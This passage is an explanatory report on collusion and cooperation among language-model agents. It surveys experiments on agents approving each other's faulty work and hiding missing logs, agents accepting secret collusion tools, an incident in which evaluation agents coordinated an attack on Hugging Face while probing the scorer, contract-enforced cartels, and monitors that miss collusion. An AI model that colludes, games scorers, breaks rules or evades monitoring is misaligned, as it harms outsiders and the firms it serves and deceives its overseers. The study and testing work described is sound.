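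Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found more support for this defence in a version of the game limited to checking code. He let pairs of GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents develop the habit, then removed the message limit and planted faulty work. The agents read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, none of the GPT-6 Luna agents falsely said yes, even though their partner lost 10 points if they truthfully said no.

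However, the prompt told agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Agents could always reject work, and under this policy a rejection meant only that the agent had not seen the required evidence. Accepting also did real damage. In Luo and colleagues' runs of the untrained Qwen3.6 under the message limit, about 13% of the work was faulty, and the agents accepted roughly four-fifths of it.

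Untrained Qwen3.6 agents broke the rule even when they could have followed it. In separate runs without the tight message limit, the agents received the complete log 63% of the time, according to a check that ignored formatting. In another 35% of verdicts, they accepted the work without the complete log, so they accepted nearly every time it was missing. Some of those logs may have been almost complete, but the agents could have asked for the rest and did not.

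### Approvals that outlast the reward

If the agents accepted each other's work only to earn points, they should stop when it no longer earns them any. To test this, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs per model just after their second round of mutual acceptance, then resumed each history several times, changing one condition at a time. The table shows how often both agents then accepted without the log.

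| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

New pairs of agents that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and the agents' memory of the reward sustained it. The unexplained penalty may have done little because it was hard to notice. It cancelled the 10 points for accepting good work, so an agent whose partner had done the task properly earned 0 points whether it accepted or rejected the work.

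Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of earlier rounds. With the reward stopped, the agents that kept their memory still accepted work without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts for the three models, while the newcomers never did. Since the newcomers did not return the favour, the experienced agents do not appear to have been trading approvals. They seem to have learned that a summary is good enough evidence.

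Cahyono concludes that the agents adapted reasonably at first, and that the problem is that the habit persisted. This seems right for most pairs, though "collusion" in the ordinary sense best describes those that openly agreed to break the rule. But he kept only pairs that had formed the habit within ten rounds, so his results may overstate how firmly agents hold on to it. In a small trial with database tasks, GPT-6 Luna pairs nearly stopped approving each other's work once they knew the reward had ended, with both agents accepting in only 1 of 25 rounds.

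Models can also choose to collude when no impossible rule pushes them towards it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a secret channel or secret hints to share with one partner. They described the tools as unfair to the other players, and agents could decline without penalty. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, but often accepted the same tools when the offer left out "unfair" and similar language. The agents had instructions to score as many points as possible, so acceptance rates may be lower in ordinary office work.

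### Measuring collusion as regret

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret, the shortfall from the best joint outcome, to measure whether a group of agents is working against an organisation. It uses tasks with a known total score, such as scheduling hospital patients or dividing software jobs among engineers. If the best possible division of jobs scores 100 and the agents' choices score 88, the regret is 12.

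Regret alone does not show collusion, because agents can also lose points by mistake. The researchers therefore calculate how much more each agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. Suppose two agents share a secret channel and could each have scored 1 more point this way, while the others could each have scored 4 more. The pair's coalition advantage is 4 − 1, or 3. A positive figure means the pair did better for itself than the others did.

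Regret is a useful measure only if it is calculated from a suitable score. In the mutual-approval experiment, pairs that accepted everything came close to the highest possible score, so regret calculated from that score would have counted against the agents that followed the rule. To avoid this, the firm would have to include the value of a proper check in the score.

In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel but did not tell them to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, compared with runs that had only a public channel. This is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each model would give 11 or more about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined score, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a secret channel also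 gives agents more room to communicate, and that their test cannot separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

A language model also rated the agents' conversations for signs of collusion. When the agents were not told to collude, the rating rose by at least 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5 in only 2 of the 19 models. Models whose agents talked more suspiciously did not tend to gain a larger advantage. Some agents gained at the others' expense without saying anything suspicious. Others planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

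They suggest several reasons agents may not carry out such a plan. Colluders may coordinate badly, lack any action that would achieve their aim, or face safeguards that stop them. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often had too few options. In the software task, colluders that claimed authority or offered favours sometimes did worse than colluders that used no persuasion, because they all picked the same attractive job. A model may also write the messages its prompt calls for and then make the choice it would have made anyway.

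Each task in Colosseum ends after one set of choices, and the auditor already knows which agents might form a coalition. The method would therefore miss habits that develop over several rounds, such as the habit of approving work without logs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. As in the mutual-approval experiment, many of the agents had mistakenly been given a task that they could not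 complete honestly. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Those agents were often unreliable, and the data did not capture all of the activity.

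## Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition compared

Self-interested agents can cooperate if the organisation changes the situation in which they meet, for example by enforcing their promises. A cooperation mechanism is an addition to a game, such as a contract or a record of past behaviour, that can make cooperation an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues compared four such mechanisms in CoopEval, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

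With repetition, the same agents keep meeting. With reputation, an agent gets a new partner every round and can read about that partner's past. A mediator is a program that chooses moves for any agents that delegate to it. A contract transfers points between agents depending on what each one does.

### Four dilemmas

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma from the records example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were:

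- **Public goods game:** This is a smaller version of the common-fund game. Each of three players keeps or contributes 1 point and the fund grows by half, so a contributor gets back only half a point.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by dropping to 4, and the same reasoning takes them both down to 2.
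- **Trust game:** An investor has $1 in a business and decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate, each gets $10. But the owner could keep all $20, so a wary investor holds back and each ends up with $4.

The six models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners changed each round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

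The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
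| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected and took advantage of GPT-4o, which was more cooperative. GPT-4o scored −13%, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected.

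Contracts did best overall, but their lead over mediators came mainly from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediators did equally well and repetition was close behind. In the trust game, repetition did best. A contract may therefore add little to a simple exchange between two agents that meet regularly. Repetition did much worse in the public goods game, which has three players, and in the traveller's dilemma, which has four options instead of two.

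### How a contract changes the payoffs

Suppose the two purchasing agents sign a contract that requires an agent that defects to transfer 1.5 points to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns an agent half a point more whatever the other does, so it is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because defecting gained an agent 1 point in the original game. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the payment has to exceed both T − R and P − S. If both agents cooperate, neither pays.

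In CoopEval, the agents wrote the contracts themselves. Each proposed a payment for every action, all of them voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. One good proposal was therefore often enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, compared with 94% in the public goods game. The trust game was harder because the payment has to be at least 10 points to stop the owner from keeping the proceeds, and most models succeeded in only 50–67% of their proposals.

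Contracts can also move points from one signatory to another, so a party may be better off not signing even when the total is high. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

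### How a mediator changes the choice

A mediator needs no payments. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. The table shows the row agent's points.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

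Delegating is at least as good as any other choice in every column, and it earns 1 point more than defecting if the other agent delegates too. The two firms could get the same effect from a service that collects both sets of delivery records and releases them only when it has both.

The mediator has to refuse to cooperate when only one agent delegates to it. The CoopEval prompts include an example of a mediator that cooperates however many players delegate. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating, so an agent does better by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

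Weaker models also had trouble using a good mediator. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 24% under mediation. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Agents that had signed a contract faced a simpler remaining decision, which helps explain why contracts did better among a mix of strong and weak models.

### What a reputation has to record

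Changing partners reduced cooperation. The average score fell from 59% with a fixed partner to 32% or 23% with a new one every round, and in the traveller's dilemma the models did no better than with no mechanism.

Reputation is harder to get right in theory, too. Suppose agent A meets agent B, which defected on an innocent partner in the last round. If nobody punishes B, it loses nothing by defecting, so A should punish it by defecting. This also earns A 1 extra point. But if the record shows only actions, A's later partners cannot tell that B deserved it. If they all defect on A from then on, A loses 1 point in every later round, which adds up to 4 points when δ is 0.8. A therefore does better by cooperating with B. If every agent reasons this way, B can keep defecting unpunished. Game theorists call agents like A second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave the punishing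 to others.

To prevent this, the record has to show whom an agent defected on. Under a rule called standing, every agent starts as good and becomes bad only by defecting on a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones. A can now defect on B, gain the extra point and stay good, so it has no reason to cooperate with B. But to apply the rule, A has to know whether B's victim was good, which depends on whom the victim had defected on earlier, and so on back to the first round.

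Tewolde and colleagues tested two kinds of record, both limited to the last three rounds. The shorter one showed the partner's own recent games, and the fuller one added the histories of the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with the fuller record in all four games, and the researchers conclude that the extra information did more harm than good. That conclusion is less certain because the fuller record did better in two of the five settings when they varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma.

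The models also used the records poorly. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time, which gave many agents a bad record from the start.

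Reputation becomes more fragile when agents have different information. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Hilbe and colleagues that well-known rules for judging others can become unstable when observations are private, incomplete or sometimes wrong. Suppose A defects on B with good reason, but C believes that B is good. C then labels A as bad and defects on it, which looks unjustified to everyone who knows what B did. A firm can avoid some of these disagreements among its own agents by keeping one log they can all read.

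Agents at different firms may have to rely on what others tell them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses agents that never meet the same partner twice and learn about each other through public gossip. In experiments with people, gossip could replace direct observation even when it was inaccurate. However, software agents can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) argues that such false identities are a bigger problem with agents than with people, so a reputation system needs a reliable way to link each agent to the firm behind it.

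### Selection for higher scores

If firms keep switching to the models that earn the most, cooperative models might disappear. To test this, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models that scored well against the current population gained share from the others.

Without a mechanism, this pushed out the more cooperative models, and the average score fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the score rose to 99% or 100%, because the models that used the mechanism well replaced those that did not. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, where each game mixes many models.

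A model's early success was a poor predictor of its later success. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst. It may have been benefiting from weaker models that later disappeared.

The simulation can only change the shares of six existing models. Real competition would also lead developers to train new models, some of which might exploit a badly written contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work, so the scores near 100% do not show that the mechanisms would withstand such agents.

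### Which equilibrium the agents reach

In theory, all the mechanisms can work. Theorem 1 in the CoopEval paper covers any outcome that every player would prefer to an equilibrium of the game. With a mediator or a contract, the players can get the payoffs of that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where carrying out any threat would be in the players' interest. The same is true of repetition and of reputation with a full record, provided δ is high enough. For reputation with a record of actions alone, the paper proves only a weaker result that allows empty threats.

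The theorem does not guarantee that agents will reach the better outcome, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium. A contract needs every signature, for example, so an agent that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing. The theorem covers mechanisms whose scores ranged from 23% to 80%, so it cannot explain those differences, which depend on how easily models find the better equilibrium and stick to it.

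Some contract designs rule out the bad equilibria. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove that if the players observe everything and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest total payoff. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that such designs can split the gain very unevenly. For example, one agent in the prisoner's dilemma could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that both cooperate and the other agent pays it 0.9 points. The other agent accepts because 1.1 points is better than 1, and the proposer gets 2.9.

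### Contracts that agents negotiate

Contracts in CoopEval consist of one number per action. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested longer agreements in a board game called CT-Bench.

Two agents cross a board of 16 squares between opposite corners, and an agent uses up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the goal square. Half of the squares between start and goal are red and the other half are blue. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing. Both agents can finish alone on 20 boards, neither can on another 20, and only the red agent can on the other 40.

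In the main version, the agents cannot swap chips. They can only promise to pay for each other's future moves, and they can break a promise when the move comes. Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- **Coded contract:** The agents agree on who pays for which squares. A separate language model, the judge, turns this into a structured record, and both agents confirm it. A program then makes the payments automatically, and an agent that cannot pay scores 0.
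- **Plain-language contract:** The agents make the same kind of agreement, but the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- **Points contract:** Each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

| Contract | Share of highest possible joint score | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
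| Points | 78% | 62% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% |

Only the coded contract clearly helped, and it helped only some models. With it, Qwen3-30B pairs raised their joint score from 52% to 82% of the maximum, Qwen3-235B pairs from 66% to 90%, and GPT-4.1 pairs from 72% to 88%. The other three models already scored between 84% and 97% without it, and their results barely changed.

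The benefit also depended on the delay between a promise and its fulfilment. In a second version of the game, agents could swap chips on the spot, which left no promise to break and less for a contract to fix. The joint score was 81% without a contract and 84% with a coded one.

### Why plain language did worse

On the boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 46% with a plain-language contract and 79% with a coded one. The plain-language contracts were no less generous than the coded ones, as both covered about 2.6 squares per game. The two agents together needed help with four squares, so they still had to arrange help with the rest during the game.

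With plain-language contracts, the agents proposed only about half as many of these payments. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in 94% of cases, compared with 74% under coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that agents relied too much on the plain-language agreement and missed what it left out. A structured list of squares may make the gaps easier to see.

The judge was probably not the cause, since it made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved as covered by a contract. This count excludes moves it wrongly refused to cover.

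### Reliable and unreliable partners

Most CT-Bench games paired a model with its own copy, but Wyse and colleagues also mixed models on the boards where neither could finish alone. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 without a contract and 54 with a coded one. When Qwen3-30B moved first, it kept 6% of its promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 79%. The contract also raised Qwen3-30B's average score, from 51.5 to 65.2 when it moved first and from 8 to 47.2 when it moved second.

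When GPT-4.1 played Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept all its promises, their combined score fell from about 130 to 120 under the contract, and GPT-4.1 bore most of the loss. This comparison uses only 20 boards for each order of play, but it suggests that reliable agents can do worse under a fixed agreement than when they cooperate informally, perhaps because the agreement ties them to routes and payments they would otherwise adjust. A firm could save detailed contracts for partners it has not yet tested.

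### When one side does not need the deal

The weakest results came from the boards where only the red agent could finish alone. Suppose the red agent can take the shortest route with its own chips and score 70, while the blue agent needs one red chip to finish. If the red agent uses one of its chips for that move, its score falls to 65 and the blue agent's rises from 0 to 75. Both gain if the blue agent gives the red agent more than 5 points in return.

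The agents rarely found such deals. When they had no contract in the main version of the game, the two agents in a pair never both beat the scores they could reach alone. With contracts, both did on 6–10% of these boards. Under coded contracts, the blue agent's average score rose by 68%, while the red agent's did not change significantly.

Almost half of the coded contracts on these boards had each agent pay for the same number of squares. In the example, this one-for-one exchange gives the whole gain to the blue agent and leaves the red agent with 70, exactly what it could get alone. Wyse and colleagues count this as a failure because the red agent has to do strictly better than that. To gain from a coded contract, the red agent would have to work out which route it could take if the blue agent paid for more squares, and the researchers suspect the models failed to do this.

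Points contracts were easier to skew in one agent's favour. On 39% of these boards, only one agent would receive anything from the other. In one negotiation, the red GPT-4.1 agent first demanded all 20 points and settled for 18. Yet these contracts hardly raised the share of games in which both agents finished. They reward an agent for its partner's success, but the agents still have to rely on promises to exchange chips.

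GPT-4.1 agents in the stronger position negotiated a net 12.9 points when both sides could see each other's chips and routes, and 5.1 when neither side could. A purchasing agent that depends on one supplier could get better terms by not revealing that dependence.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompts also described each one as "a selfish agent", partly to keep them from being too generous, so the results do not show how agents with ordinary instructions would negotiate.

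### What a contract needs outside a game

In both experiments, the software that ran the game saw every move and enforced the terms without cost. Suppose an enforcer instead detects a defection with probability d, and wrongly charges a cooperating agent with probability f. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting still gains 1 point but raises the agent's expected payment by only (d − f)t, where t is the payment for each defection. The contract then makes cooperation dominant only if

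**t > 1/(d − f)**

If the enforcer catches half of all defections and wrongly charges cooperators 10% of the time, the payment has to be above 2.5 instead of 1. If it cannot distinguish defectors from cooperators, no payment is large enough. For example, a program can confirm that a supplier's delivery records arrived but may not be able to check whether they are accurate, so an agent could meet the contract by sending a useless file.

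Someone also has to collect the payment. Inside one firm, management can do this, as it would with an internal charge for stock. Firms that deal with each other can go to court, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists costly enforcement and incomplete terms among the main weaknesses of legal contracts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that software will be more useful in the short term, including smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. These programs still need correct information about what happened, and they will carry out even badly written terms. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* mentions a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting lopsided payoffs in such commitments.

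A mediator needs even more trust, because it acts for the agents. A service that holds two firms' delivery records could sell them to a competitor. *Conditional Recall* cites research by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who exploit what they learn from bidders. This behaviour makes many standard auction designs unworkable unless something binds the auctioneer too.

Contracts also have to deal with situations the parties did not expect. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that rules about actions are hard to write because they may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation. It proposes that agents agree to share rewards instead. A buyer and a supplier could split the savings from fewer late deliveries without listing every step each must take. Sharing rewards gives agents a reason to help each other, but they still have to work out how.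 In CT-Bench, contracts that shared points helped much less than those that specified payments for particular squares.

The power to make binding commitments also has uses that a firm would not want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that it makes threats as well as promises more credible. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can guarantee that payment will restore the data. An agent can also commit itself to a mistake, and if nobody can intervene, the firm has to accept the result.

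### Enforcing a cartel

A contract works the same way whether the cooperation helps or harms outsiders. In the example of the three bottled-water sellers, a seller that undercut the $2.15 floor gained $12.70 on the first day. If a contract made any seller pay the others $13 for each day it priced below the floor, undercutting while the others kept to it would lose money, however impatient the seller was.

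Courts do not enforce such agreements, which *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) identifies as an important obstacle to cartels. Leniency programmes are another obstacle, because they let a firm that reports a cartel escape some or all of its fine. Smart contracts could weaken the first obstacle. If the three sellers each paid a deposit into a program that read their public prices, the program could deduct the $13 without a court.

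One of the four CoopEval games, the traveller's dilemma, rewards this kind of agreement. Two sellers "cooperate" by both naming the highest price, and contracts raised their score from 6% to 71%. The payoffs exclude customers, so the score does not reflect what customers would lose. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others and recommend using their results with caution.

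A firm that lets its agents sign contracts could therefore have its payment system block any that depend on a competitor's prices.

### Training and prompting for cooperation

A firm could also try to make the agents themselves more cooperative, by training them on moral decisions or prompting them to consider others or think long term. Tewolde and colleagues object that this relies on every user and developer choosing to do so. A retailer can instruct its own agent but not its supplier's. The effect on its own agent is also uncertain, since the models in Han and colleagues' experiment sometimes cooperated more when told to be selfish.

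Cooperative agents can also lose out to selfish ones, as GPT-4o did when there was no mechanism to protect it. But agents can be trained to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning often leads agents to defect on each other. Agents trained instead with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account that the other agent is learning too, earned more together in three two-player dilemmas, and greedy agents could not exploit them. Such an agent could cooperate with a supplier's agent even where no contract is possible, though it might still have to defect if the supplier's agent did.

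Contracts can work even between agents that care only about their own scores. In CoopEval, the models mostly cited their own interest as the reason for cooperating under the mechanisms. But an agent that cooperates only out of self-interest will also join a cartel if that is profitable. To prevent this, a firm has to rely on the agent's training and instructions, or on controls that block price agreements.

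## How an organisation can test for defection and wasteful bargaining

A firm can look for many of these problems before its agents handle real work. Reid and colleagues, who described the retailer whose agents fought over stock, recommend four stages of testing, each with more at stake than the last. The firm starts with simple simulations, then runs the agents in an isolated copy of the real system, then tries them on a small scale under close supervision, and finally puts them into full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict earlier results, the firm should find out why before it continues.

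These methods are for systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and a firm can wrongly believe that its system is one of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers gains an outside agent as soon as one of those people starts using an agent. After that, the firm can configure only its own agents.

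An invented example shows how the stages might work. A firm's computers provide 100 hours of processing time a week, which two departments share equally. One department's agent forecasts sales, and the other's screens payments for fraud. Each week, each department is equally likely to be busy, with 70 hours of urgent work, or quiet, with 30, and only its own agent knows which. An hour of urgent work is worth $10 to the firm, and an hour spent rerunning old jobs is worth $2. When one department is busy and the other is quiet, the firm gains $160 if the quiet one lends the other its 20 spare hours.

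### Looking for conflicts on paper

The firm can do much of the analysis before it builds anything, by writing down what each agent's score rewards, what each agent gets if the agents fail to agree, and which actions would raise an agent's score but harm the firm.

Suppose the firm scores each agent by the value of its own department's work. A quiet agent that lends 20 hours gives up $40 worth of reruns, and the busy agent that borrows them gains $200. Each week, an agent has a one-in-four chance of being the lender and the same chance of being the borrower, so an agreement to lend whenever possible is worth an average of $40 a week to each agent. Lending costs an agent $40 now and preserves future gains worth 40δ/(1 − δ) dollars, so the agreement can hold if δ is at least 1/2. If the firm scores the agents on each week alone, δ is effectively zero and neither agent has a reason to lend.

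The problem would be worse if the firm scored each agent on the number of hours its department uses. The lender would then lose the same 20 hours that the borrower gains, so no amount of patience would make lending worthwhile. This calculation explains why the agents would refuse to lend, whereas simulations might show only that they refuse.

If the agents fail to agree, each keeps its own 50 hours. That outside option changes if the fraud department can rent outside computers for $7 an hour. In a busy week it could rent 20 hours and gain $60, so the gain from borrowing inside the firm falls from $160 to $100. But if head office pays the rental bill, renting doesn't lower the fraud agent's score. The agent then has no reason to bargain, and the firm pays $140 for outside hours while its own computers rerun old jobs.

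With the first scoring method, an agent can gain at the firm's expense in two ways. An agent with little work can claim to be busy and keep its spare hours, which earns it $40 and costs the firm $160. It can also hold out for a bigger favour in return for lending them while the week's hours run out. The firm can detect false claims by comparing them with a log of the jobs the agent ran, and delays by recording when each loan starts.

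The firm may not need agents to bargain. A scheduling program that always runs urgent jobs first would capture the full $160 if the departments label their jobs honestly. Reid and colleagues (2026) advise firms to check whether a simpler automated process would be enough before using an agent. The firm can also use the scheduler as a baseline for judging the agents.

### Four measures

Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how often and how quickly agents achieve the firm's goal, and whether a different deal could have helped one agent without hurting another. They also mention questionnaires that make an agent choose between its own gain and the group's, but warn that an agent's answers may not match what it does under pressure at work. When two agents bargain repeatedly, the firm can learn most of what it needs to know from four measures.

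Suppose each agent has five chances to lend to the other over 20 weeks, and both have promised to lend every time. The fraud agent keeps its promise, but the forecasting agent lends only twice. Every loan starts on time.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible surplus | Gain achieved ÷ greatest possible gain | $1,120 ÷ $1,600 = 70% |
| Broken agreements | Promises broken ÷ promises due | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
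| Split | Each agent's gain over its outside option ÷ total gain | Forecasting 82%, fraud 18% |
| Rounds to agreement | Average for completed deals, with the share of talks that failed | See below |

The forecasting agent gains $200 from each of the five loans it receives and gives up $40 on each of the two it makes, for a total of $920. The fraud agent gains $200 twice and gives up $40 five times, for a total of $200. The fraud agent is still better off than with no lending, so its own results would not show that anything was wrong. If the forecasting agent had lent only once, the fraud agent would have broken even.

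The firm has to calculate the rate of broken agreements as a share of the promises that came due, whereas the vending-machine tests gave counts. It also has to decide which broken promises to excuse. For example, if the job log shows that the forecasting agent kept its hours for urgent work, breaking its promise was not defection.

Delay reduces the share of the possible surplus that the agents achieve. Suppose they exchange one offer a day, starting before the week begins, and the 20 spare hours are spread evenly over five days. Each extra round uses up 4 hours and costs the firm $32. If the agents agree in the third round, only 12 hours are left. Lending all 12 gains $96, or 60% of the possible $160. If they agree to lend only 9, the gain is $72, or 45%. Of the $88 lost, $64 comes from delay and $24 from leaving 3 of the remaining hours unlent. The firm could reduce the loss from delay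 by limiting the number of rounds, but this would not reduce the loss from unlent hours.

Leaving failed talks out of the average number of rounds can make bargaining look more efficient than it is. If eight negotiations end in a deal in the first round and two fail after five, the average is one round for completed deals but 1.8 for all ten negotiations. The firm should report the 20% failure rate alongside the average.

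### Running the simulation

According to Reid and colleagues, a simulation should include the agents, their surroundings, their messaging system and any controls on what they can do. The agents should have the same prompts and tools they will have at work, because even a small change in wording can alter how a group behaves. In the computing example, the firm could give the agents job lists from past months and simulate 20 weeks at a time. It should not tell them which week is the last, because knowing would give them a reason to stop lending that they would not have at work.

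Before treating an agent's choices as strategy, the firm should check that the agent understands the rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated races to develop AI, tests whether an agent can recall the rules, work out the current state and calculate the result of a move. The firm could ask an agent that refuses to lend hours how many it would have left after lending 12 of its 50, and what it would lose. An agent that gets this wrong needs better instructions or a calculator, and its refusal is weak evidence that it is unwilling to cooperate.

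The firm can then pair each agent with several partners:

- a copy of itself
- an agent that runs on another model
- a program that always lends
- a program that never lends
- a program that breaks one promise in four

The program that always lends shows whether the agent exploits a generous partner. The one that never lends shows whether the agent stops lending and reports the problem, or keeps giving hours away. The unreliable program shows whether one broken promise ends cooperation for good, as it did with GPT-4 in the repeated games. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents contradictory goals or withholding information from one of them. They suggest that testers work independently of the development team, which has deadlines to meet.

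The firm should test each pairing both with free-form messages and with only numerical offers, such as "20 hours now for 20 hours later". It has a reason to allow messages if they raise the share of the possible surplus that the agents capture, but if they only add rounds, it could save time by using numerical offers alone. With five partners and two ways of communicating, each agent has ten conditions to test, and more if the firm also varies the wording of the prompt.

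The firm also has to repeat each condition, because the agents' choices vary from run to run. Even if an agent breaks no promises in 30 runs, it could still do so in almost 10% of runs overall. After 300 runs without a broken promise, this upper limit falls to about 1%. The 20 weeks within a run do not count as separate tests, because the agents remember what happened earlier.

To allow for differences between the simulation and real work, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, a 4% failure rate becomes 12%. But if the simulation produced no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor. The firm could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given its results. After 30 runs without a failure, that rate is about 10%, which a factor of 3 raises to about 30%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and Reid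 and colleagues offer no data for setting it.

### Using a model to read the messages

Hundreds of runs produce too many messages for people to read, so a firm might have another language model check them for signs of trouble. For the retailer, Reid and colleagues suggest using a model to classify each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get round a rule. A rise in split orders would be a warning even if both agents were meeting their targets.

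The firm should first compare the model's labels with those of human readers, and repeat this whenever it changes the task or either model. Even an accurate model will raise many false alarms if misconduct is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages try to get round a rule, and the model flags 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. It then flags 45 messages correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about a third of its warnings are right.

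The model that reads the agents' messages should also differ from the agents it checks. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Even with a different model, messages are incomplete evidence, because agents can gain at others' expense without writing anything suspicious. The log of hours lent and used is more reliable than the messages.

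### Checking offers automatically

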